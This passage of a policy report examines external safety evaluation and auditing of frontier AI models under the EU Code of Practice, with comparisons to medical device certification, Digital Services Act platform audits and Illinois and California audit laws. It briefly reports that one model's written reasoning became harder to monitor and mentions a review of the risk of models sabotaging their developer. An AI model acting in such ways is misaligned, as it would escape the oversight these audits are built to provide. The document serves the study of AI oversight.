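Small increases could also add up. If each version scores one point more than the last and serves as the reference for the next, a model ten versions later could score ten points above the original without any external testing. The Code is unclear on whether this is allowed. A reference model released since July 2025 must have "completed" the full assessment, and on a strict reading, a model that skipped the external part has not done so. The AI Office could settle the question by requiring developers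 to compare each new model directly with one that external evaluators have tested.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering models already proven comparably safe. The exception is less strict than that, because the company makes the comparison itself and the AI Office sees the justification only in the Model Report, the safety report the company sends it for each model.

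### The exception for a failed search

A company may also go without an external evaluator if it looked for a qualified one early and failed to appoint any. One example of an adequate search in the Code is a public call open for 20 business days, and the company must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It does not have to postpone the release, and the Code does not specify how much more cautious it must be.

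This exception is weak because the company controls the terms on offer. An evaluator might decline because the company offers only five days of testing, refuses access to the version without safeguards or wants a veto over publication. Appendix 3.5 does not expressly require the company to offer reasonable terms during the search. The Code directs signatories to interpret their commitments in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could reject a search that was bound to fail. But the Office would normally learn of the search from the Model Report, when the model was already on sale or about to be.

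The gap also depends on how many evaluators there are. It is probably smaller for cyber offence than for harmful manipulation, where testing is less mature. Demand for evaluators is rising. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the supply of evaluators does not grow with demand, more companies will be able to say truthfully that they found none.

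Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support or resources to help them meet the duty. Larger ones have no such option.

### One release, step by step

In this example, a developer plans to release a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessor. The exception for similarly safe models does not apply, so the developer looks for an evaluator. The table gives times in business days from the start of the search.

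| Business day | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Public call for evaluators | Example in the Code |
| 21–30 | Selection, contract and background checks | Assumption |
| 31–50 | External evaluation, from design to analysis | Example in the Code |
| 51–55 | Decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Assumption |
| 56 | Release, with a full or interim Model Report | Deadline in the Code |
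| 71 | Full Model Report, if the company delayed it | Limit of 15 business days in the Code |

The pre-release process takes 11 weeks, but it need not delay the release by that long, because the developer can find an evaluator and sign a contract while the model is still in training. Only the last 25 business days, or five weeks, require a nearly finished model. Competitors may release something in that time, so the developer still has a reason to shorten the test.

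By about day 46, two weeks before release, the developer must also have confirmed its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the risks it considers acceptable. It must then give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days. In this example, the evaluator is still testing at the day 46 deadline, so the developer must commit to its criteria before it sees the final results. The developer can update the Framework later, but it must record what it changed and why.

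Suppose the evaluator finds on day 45 that the model can break into a realistic company network. If the Framework treats that ability as unacceptable without stronger safeguards, the developer must add them and assess the risk again before release. A second external test of 20 days would move the release to day 76. A shorter test of the new safeguards might be enough, because the developer can reuse results that still hold. The evaluator cannot block the release, and the developer decides what an ambiguous finding means.

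The Model Report must contain, among other things:

- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results and methods of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow;
- an explanation of how the company chose its evaluator, or why an exception applied;
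- a description of the access and resources that the evaluator received;
- an account of whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision to release.

The company can either describe the evaluator's access itself or arrange for the evaluator to give this information directly to the AI Office. The second option is valuable because an evaluator who had too little time could tell the regulator so, but the company decides whether to use it.

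The AI Office must receive the report by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the reasons for release and any role the evaluator's input played in that decision, but it can omit the evaluator's report and the detailed test results. In the example, customers could use the model for three weeks before the Office received either.

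The public may learn less than the full Model Report contains, because companies must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary needs to describe the results only in general terms. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act.

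### Time and access in practice

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, roughly a quarter of the time the Code considers appropriate for most tests. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules at that point.

In 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Even a government institute with long experience of testing can therefore lose access to a new model if the developer decides against it. Anthropic did not necessarily break the Code, since a signatory can choose a different evaluator. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it.

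OpenAI's system card, or safety document, for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra points to a different problem. Martino Lena reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as OpenAI intends. Evaluators who rely on the written reasoning will learn less from the same access and may need to examine the model's internal activity instead.

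The AI Office seems to lack complete information about how much access providers give external evaluators. In August 2026 the Commission asked providers for this information, although signatories' Model Reports should already include it. Some reports may have been too vague, or the Commission may have wanted the same information from companies that had not signed the Code.

### The AI Office's scoring system

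The Code's definition of a qualified and independent evaluator leaves many cases open, such as a university laboratory that has received free computing time from the company it tests, or a consultancy that earns a third of its income from that company. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators to help it judge such cases.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on the subject and gave them nine days to apply. Applicants needed experience in testing general-purpose models for systemic risks, or a record of influential work on governing such tests. The Commission's AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July. The Office published a report on the workshop on 21 October.

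According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system scores evaluators on two sets of criteria. The first concerns qualification, meaning knowledge of the risk and the skills to test for it. The second concerns independence from the provider, which has three parts:

- financial independence, which a large share of income from one provider could threaten;
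- managerial independence, which could suffer if the two organisations shared directors;
- operational independence, which would be in doubt if the evaluator could work only with the provider's staff and tools.

The Commission names the three parts, and the examples here illustrate what each could mean.

Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in the written report. Many participants probably work for organisations that the Office would score, so they knew the practical difficulties well but also had an interest in the outcome.

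A score can show differences of degree that a pass or fail would hide, but its usefulness depends on how the Office combines the criteria. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for both. An average would rank them equally, although a reassuring report from the first deserves more suspicion. A minimum independence score above 3 would exclude the first evaluator, but if few organisations reached the minimum, companies could more easily claim that they had found no qualified evaluator.

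The Office would also need information that companies are not required to report. In the Model Report, a company must justify its choice of evaluator against the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. It does not have to disclose how much it pays the evaluator or any previous contracts between them. The Office could ask for these details, but requiring them in every report would be simpler.

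The October report sets out the Office's current views, which it may revise as evaluation methods develop. The report gives no organisation accreditation or any other official status, and an evaluator that meets the criteria cannot present itself as approved by the EU. The workshop did not cover the requirements for independent experts whom the Commission appoints to examine a model.

Membership of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators does not mean that the Office has approved an evaluator either. The network brings together research institutions, businesses and public bodies to improve methods for testing general-purpose models. It grew out of a workshop in December 2024 that more than 70 organisations attended. Under the 2026 call, individuals and organisations belong to it if they agreed to join when they took part in that workshop or a second one in April 2025. The network gives the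 Office a list of people to consult, but a company looking for an independent evaluator would still have to check each member's ties to the industry.

### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator that depends on a developer for work has a reason not to displease it. NPR found that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The small number of customers makes this worse. If the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs expected all spent the same amount on evaluation, each would make up 7% to 20% of the market, so an evaluator could lose a large part of its possible income by offending one of them.

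A company can influence an evaluation without anyone reporting false results. It can choose an evaluator known for mild reports, or ask the evaluator to test only the risks on which the model is likely to do well. It can also shape a result through its instructions on scoring. Martino Lena points to the treatment of refusals in the GPT-6 Astra system card. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 40 and fails the other 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method, but 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method. A company that wanted a lower score could ask its evaluator to use the other one, and the report would still describe accurately what happened in the test.

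Evaluators have considerable room for judgement, given the state of the science. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. When a result could reasonably be read as either worrying or reassuring, an evaluator who hopes for another contract may unconsciously favour the reassuring reading.

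Developers can also put pressure on evaluators over publication. When evaluators study a model after its release, the Code limits how long the company can hold back their findings, normally to 30 business days, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. These protections appear in the provisions on monitoring, and the Code does not expressly extend them to evaluators hired before release. Under the Code, including those evaluators' reports in the Model Report should leave them in control of publication. But existing confidentiality obligations still apply, so a restrictive contract could keep their findings from the public and perhaps from the AI Office.

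Companies also have reason to want a credible evaluator, because a report from an organisation that never criticises its clients does little to persuade a regulator or a cautious customer. Evaluators may lose their reputation if they miss an obvious danger. These incentives work best when outsiders can see how the evaluator did its work. Without that, badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns.

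### Ways to make evaluators more independent

Disclosure would be the easiest remedy to introduce. Each evaluator could state what the company paid, what share of its income this represented, how long it had the model, which requests for access the company refused and whether the company changed the report. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the findings. But the evaluator would still depend on the company, and if every evaluator had similar ties, readers would have no better alternative.

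Pooled fees would weaken the financial tie between providers and their evaluators. Providers would pay into a common fund according to their turnover or number of releases, and the fund would pay the evaluators. An evaluator would then not lose its fee for writing a critical report, but it could still lose the next job if providers chose their own evaluators. Someone would also have to decide how much testing the fund should buy, and providers with few releases might object to paying for other providers' evaluations.

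The AI Office could choose the evaluator itself from a list of qualified organisations, taking into account the risk and any existing ties. To avoid delaying releases, it would need to hear of them early, know which evaluators were available and assign one within days. Companies would also worry about giving secrets to an organisation they had not chosen. Alternatively, the company could propose three evaluators and the Office could pick one. This would let the company exclude evaluators it did not trust with its secrets, but it could also exclude the strictest ones. Either version would need at least a change to the Code, which currently requires the company to appoint the evaluator.

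Cooling-off periods would limit movement of staff between evaluators and developers. For example, a person who had led an evaluation could not take a job at the company for a year. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would make recruitment somewhat harder in a field where many people work for a developer at some point. A ban on repeat contracts between organisations would be much harder to sustain. If a company released a model every four months and could not use the same evaluator again for two years, it would need six qualified evaluators for each risk. Each new evaluator would also have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

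Pooled fees and assignment of evaluators by the AI Office work better together than separately, because an evaluator can depend on a company for both its current fee and its next contract. Both measures would take time to set up, and the Office would need enough expert staff to match evaluators to models. Disclosure could start sooner, because the Office can already ask companies about the terms on which they hire evaluators.

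## European experience with medical device certifiers and platform auditors

In the EU, medical device manufacturers and the largest online platforms choose and pay private organisations to check that they comply with the law. AI developers choose and pay external evaluators in the same way under the Code of Practice. Certifiers have assessed medical devices since the 1990s, and auditors published their first reports on online platforms in late 2024. In both systems, assessors have tended to check procedures and documents more closely than the product itself.

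### Accreditation and designation

A manufacturer can sell a simple medical device, such as a bandage, after declaring for itself that the device complies with EU law. A riskier device, such as a pacemaker, needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products. A national authority assesses organisations that want this status, notifies the Commission of those it designates and continues to supervise them. The manufacturer chooses any notified body in the EU that covers its type of device, and pays that body's fees. The certificate allows it to sell the device throughout the EU.

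Designation gives an organisation the legal power to certify, whereas accreditation is formal recognition that it is competent. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state has a single national accreditation body, which must not seek profit or compete with the organisations it accredits. It assesses applicants against international standards in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products. Its assessors examine each applicant's staff, methods, equipment and impartiality, and return regularly. National accreditation bodies also review one another, so that accreditation in one country is accepted in the others.

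For many products, governments accept accreditation as evidence that an organisation deserves designation. For medical devices, the national authority carries out its own assessment of the organisation. Without designation, a laboratory accredited to measure the strength of implant shells could produce a credible test report but could not issue the certificate a manufacturer needs to sell the implant.

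### The PIP breast implants

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. EU law required the certifier to review the design documents, audit the quality system, inspect the factory and return periodically.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*. It never inspected PIP's business records or asked anyone to inspect the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and many thousands of women had received them.

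One of these women, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would have cost very little. A German appeal court nevertheless found no fault, because it considered announced visits sufficient as long as nobody suspected the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required of certifiers. The Court of Justice held that:

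- A certifier has no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.
- The certifier's involvement is meant to protect patients, but national law determines whether patients can claim compensation from it.

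The judges accepted that certifiers need some discretion, since the law already holds them to strict requirements of independence and expertise. But they also said that a certifier could not do its job if it were free to ignore signs of a problem. The weakness of this compromise is that a certifier that checks very little will rarely find evidence that obliges it to look further. PIP's invoices might have raised suspicion, but TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to read them.

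Leaving liability to national law also led to different results for patients. The German courts later rejected Schmitt's claim, while a French appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

The EU replaced its old rules with the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples from production or the market. Experts from the Commission and other member states take part when a national authority assesses a certifier. The regulation also requires more clinical evidence, and some devices that previously did not need a certificate now do.

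Every certifier had to apply for designation again under the new rules. Europe had roughly 80 certifiers of medical devices at the time of the PIP scandal, but fewer than 40 had been redesignated by early 2023. According to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received 1,990 certificates. Most certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody considered dangerous. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers applied for a new certificate in time.

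The EU raised its requirements for certifiers faster than certifiers could meet them, and then had to let manufacturers keep selling devices under the old certificates. A similar shortage of evaluators for frontier models would have a quicker effect, because a company that searches for an evaluator and finds none can release its model without an external test. Before applying stricter criteria for evaluators, the AI Office would do well to count how many could meet them.

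### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act uses notified bodies only for high-risk AI systems. These bodies assess, for example, some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, the provider assesses its own system.

Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose AI models, and a certificate from one would not satisfy the duties in Article 55. If a manufacturer builds a diagnostic device on a frontier model, a notified body may have to assess the device for its medical purpose, but it would not assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

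An organisation that works as a notified body could also test frontier models under the Code of Practice. But it would have to meet the Code's criteria for external evaluators, which the AI Office plans to assess with its own scoring system.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The audits under the Digital Services Act are a closer parallel to frontier AI, because they concern a small number of mostly foreign companies whose software changes constantly. Under Article 37, every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit each year. The platform commissions and pays for it, as Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains. The law sets several conditions for independence:

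- The auditor must not have provided non-audit services to the platform in the previous 12 months.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must not audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row.

The platform must give auditors access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which contains the detailed rules, requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. For each legal obligation, auditors reach a separate conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to report how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and explains how else it will comply. Platforms must publish the audit reports, whereas the Code of Practice requires AI developers to publish at most a summary of their safety reports.

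Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. EY audited the services of Apple, Meta and Alphabet, as well as Pinterest and Snapchat. For the other two audits, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* noted that many of the large firms had existing relationships with the platforms. Zornetta sees a further problem in the rules, which require knowledge of technology, risk management and effects on society but exclude some of the few organisations that have it because of conflicts of interest.

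### What the auditors concluded

The first auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. All the reports except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, as Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, point out. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

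| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

Zornetta reports that auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly all the platforms, even though the platforms knew that someone would check. In the second round of audits, 43% of the audit reports contained a negative conclusion on the platform's duty to tell people who report illegal content what it has decided and how to challenge the decision.

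The overall opinions are less informative because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 177 of 178 obligations gets the same verdict as one that meets half. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, while Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

The second round may not show the steady improvement that KPMG, itself one of the auditors, describes. The percentages in the table leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so they can fall without any change in the platform. If a platform fails 20 of 100 obligations, its auditor should report 20% negative conclusions. If the auditor declines to judge 10 of those failures, the figure falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%. Results for the same platform can also change sharply without a change of auditor, as when Wikipedia went from no negative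 conclusions to the highest share of any service.

### Undefined standards

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "promptly" and to take action against users who "frequently" post illegal content, but neither the Act nor the Delegated Regulation defines these terms. According to Zornetta, large audit firms warned during the consultation on the Delegated Regulation that letting auditors set their own criteria would make reports harder to compare and could undermine independence.

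Auditors often used the platform's own criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook repeated the text of the law and added "management's definition" of unclear terms where one existed. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook interpreted its duty to handle complaints in a timely way as a duty to handle them within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate.

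This approach can make a rule ineffective. Platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's auditors accepted users' stated age as the test of reasonable certainty. Under that test, a platform could show such advertising to a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 and still pass the audit.

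FTI Consulting showed that auditors can do better. It used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were written in plain language, and it disclosed its benchmark. Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves even if they sometimes disagree, because their disagreements would help regulators and platforms work out what the law requires. Solarova and colleagues want more consistency but warn that rigid standards could fail to keep up with technology. The Commission could address both concerns by setting minimum tests and letting auditors add their own.

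### Algorithms

Auditors were most cautious about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it did "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. Recommender systems contribute to many of the risks the law is meant to reduce, so these disclaimers remove a large part of the audits' value.

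Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked whether users could change what a recommender system showed them. For YouTube, EY looked at the recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY established that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG said it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period, because it did not have evidence about every change to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion and the others received positive ones, although EY had not solved this problem either. An auditor that discloses the limits of its tests can therefore make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor does not disclose them.

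The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, so the auditors may have tested more than they described. But they seem to have missed at least one problem that an ordinary user could notice. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling, and EY did not mention this as a problem. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users, have them behave in specified ways and record how the algorithm responds. This lets auditors check how the system behaves without relying on the company's documents.

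### Gaps during investigations

Many auditors decline to reach a conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. In the first round of audits, EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the large audit firms, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

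Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps. EY confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so EY did not lack access. A high but not absolute level of certainty also allows an auditor to state a conclusion on the evidence it has and acknowledge that new evidence may change it.

When FTI audited X, it did reach conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating, and found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising contributed to risks. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. FTI had also concluded that X gave researchers the data access the law requires, but the Commission preliminarily found the opposite.

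X's change of auditor shows that a platform can respond to criticism by hiring someone else, but a new auditor can also be critical. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, and FTI had taken over by 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI again appears as one of the more critical auditors. It found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough, and it rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

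The reports published by 1 December 2026 still had the same gaps. KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors, among other subjects, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein. The Commission began a general evaluation of the Digital Services Act on 4 December and aims to finish it by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The Commission could end these omissions sooner by stating that an investigation does not release auditors from their duty to reach a conclusion.

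### Applying the lessons to frontier models

The PIP case supports testing the product that customers receive. A developer could give its evaluator one version of a model and sell another, by mistake or on purpose. After release, an evaluator could buy access under an ordinary customer's name, repeat some of the earlier tests and compare the results. The developer would not know which requests came from the evaluator. This check would not cover versions that the developer uses only internally, but it would cost little and require no access to trade secrets.

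The platform audits show the danger of letting a company define the standard it is judged by. An auditor who only checked whether a developer had followed its own Safety and Security Framework could give a positive opinion even if the Framework allowed very high risks. The AI Office can reduce this danger by publishing its own interpretation of the vaguer terms in the Code, such as "appropriate" access, and by asking evaluators to say when they think a developer's threshold is too high.

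A developer that replaces a critical evaluator should also have to explain why, and the former evaluator should be free to give the AI Office its own account. Companies could still look for a more lenient evaluator, but the Office would know when to be suspicious of the next report.

Other features of the two systems do not transfer easily. A medical device certifier can have hundreds of clients and survive the loss of one, while the market for testing frontier models has only a handful of large customers. Accreditation also works best where there is a settled method. A laboratory can show that it measures the composition of silicone correctly because the chemistry is known and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. Evaluators have no comparable reference for a model's tendency to deceive. An accreditation body could now assess an evaluator's information security, record-keeping and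 impartiality, and perhaps its performance on a well-defined set of hacking tasks. Accreditation for those tasks would show that the evaluator runs the test reliably, but not that the test measures how dangerous the model is.

Frontier models also change too quickly for yearly audits. The first platform audits by EY and KPMG covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the reports came out in late 2024, so the public learned of a problem from August 2023 about 15 months later. A developer that released a new model every four months would have replaced its model three times by then. Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as how a company protects its weights, handles incidents and decides on releases. Tests of the models have to follow the release schedule, and the auditor can check once a year whether the company ran them on time.

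## Private audits of AI developers and the American audit laws

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has chosen to regulate auditors but not to require any developer to hire one. Both states leave auditing to private firms. A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives the fullest account of how such firms should do this work, and offers a scale for judging how much to rely on an audit's conclusions.

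### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how the company uses it, and its governance, such as who can approve a release. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

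An audit of a single model can be correct and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses an internal model with wider permissions.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- A model refuses a harmful request in a chat but contributes to the same harm when other software links many of its actions together.
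- The company defends its public service well but leaves the storage of its weights exposed.

The last of these is a practical concern, since thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what evaluators can see and how much time they have.

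| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Conclusion the audit can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | The auditor found no glaring problem in the system it tested |
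| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The safeguards and procedures in the sample work as the company describes |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has no major hidden training runs |
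| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | The claims hold even if the company has tried hard to deceive the auditors |

A high assurance level does not indicate how safe a company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are very poor.

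Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and they describe all these figures as very uncertain.

### One security claim at each level

A developer might claim that a criminal group of ten skilled hackers could not steal the weights of its best model without help from the developer's staff.

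- At AAL-1, the auditor would read the security policy and interview the head of security. It could report that the documents describe suitable defences and that it saw no obvious gap. It would have to trust that the defences are in use.
- At AAL-2, the auditor would check samples of access logs, study past incidents and send penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, against some of the servers that hold the weights. If they failed, it could report that the defences in the sample worked. A forgotten copy of the weights on another server could still make the claim false.
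- At AAL-3, the auditor would trace every known copy of the weights and watch for changes over several years. It could report that the claim was very probably true and had remained so. It would still depend on monitoring equipment that a determined company might have tampered with.
- At AAL-4, several teams would inspect data centres at short notice and take hardware samples apart to look for tampering. They could support the claim even to a reader who assumed that the company had tried to cheat.

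None of these audits would cover a foreign intelligence service with an agent on the developer's staff, because the claim excludes that attacker. A company could therefore earn a high assurance level for an easy claim, so a regulator needs to examine the claim as closely as the level.

### Current practice and the higher levels

Auditing in the paper's full sense did not exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they tested models far more often than they examined how companies made decisions. They usually worked under confidential contracts and produced one-off assessments. Companies often updated their systems afterward without inviting the evaluators back.

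Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. These dates look optimistic, since the same paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. An auditor at those levels must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, and even a small act can matter a great deal, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

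Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. They still acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit can show little.

### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits in its frontier AI law. Law firms and other summaries describe the Illinois audit as follows:

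- **Who is covered:** Developers of frontier models that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.
- **What the auditor checks:** Compliance with the Act's requirements for a frontier AI framework, according to Wilson Sonsini. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects of this framework, which include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the internal use of models.
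- **Who may audit:** An independent third party with appropriate experience. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must receive all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.
- **Who sees the result:** The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, reports that a summary and a redacted report must also appear within 30 days. Under Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.
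- **What can follow a bad result:** Enforcement by the Attorney General. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act. Carahsoft gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

These penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for any developer above the threshold, and about what one AAL-2 audit might cost. Under the AI Act, a provider with a turnover of €500 million could face a fine of €15 million. In Illinois, bad publicity may do more than the fine to make a developer act on a critical report.

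Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, because companies must show that their procedures work in practice. The Illinois audits could also share a weakness with the EU ones, where auditors often accepted a platform's own definition of its duties, because in Illinois the developer writes the framework. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies but contain few standards for what those policies must achieve. An Illinois auditor might therefore confirm that a company kept its promises even if the promises were too weak.

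The developer also chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the audit. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company, so an Illinois audit the developer pays for could reach AAL-2 at most.

### California: rules for auditors

California's two audit laws took their final form on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for qualified auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 does not require one either (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, nevertheless presented it as California taking the lead in assessing AI's safety risks (Sen. McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

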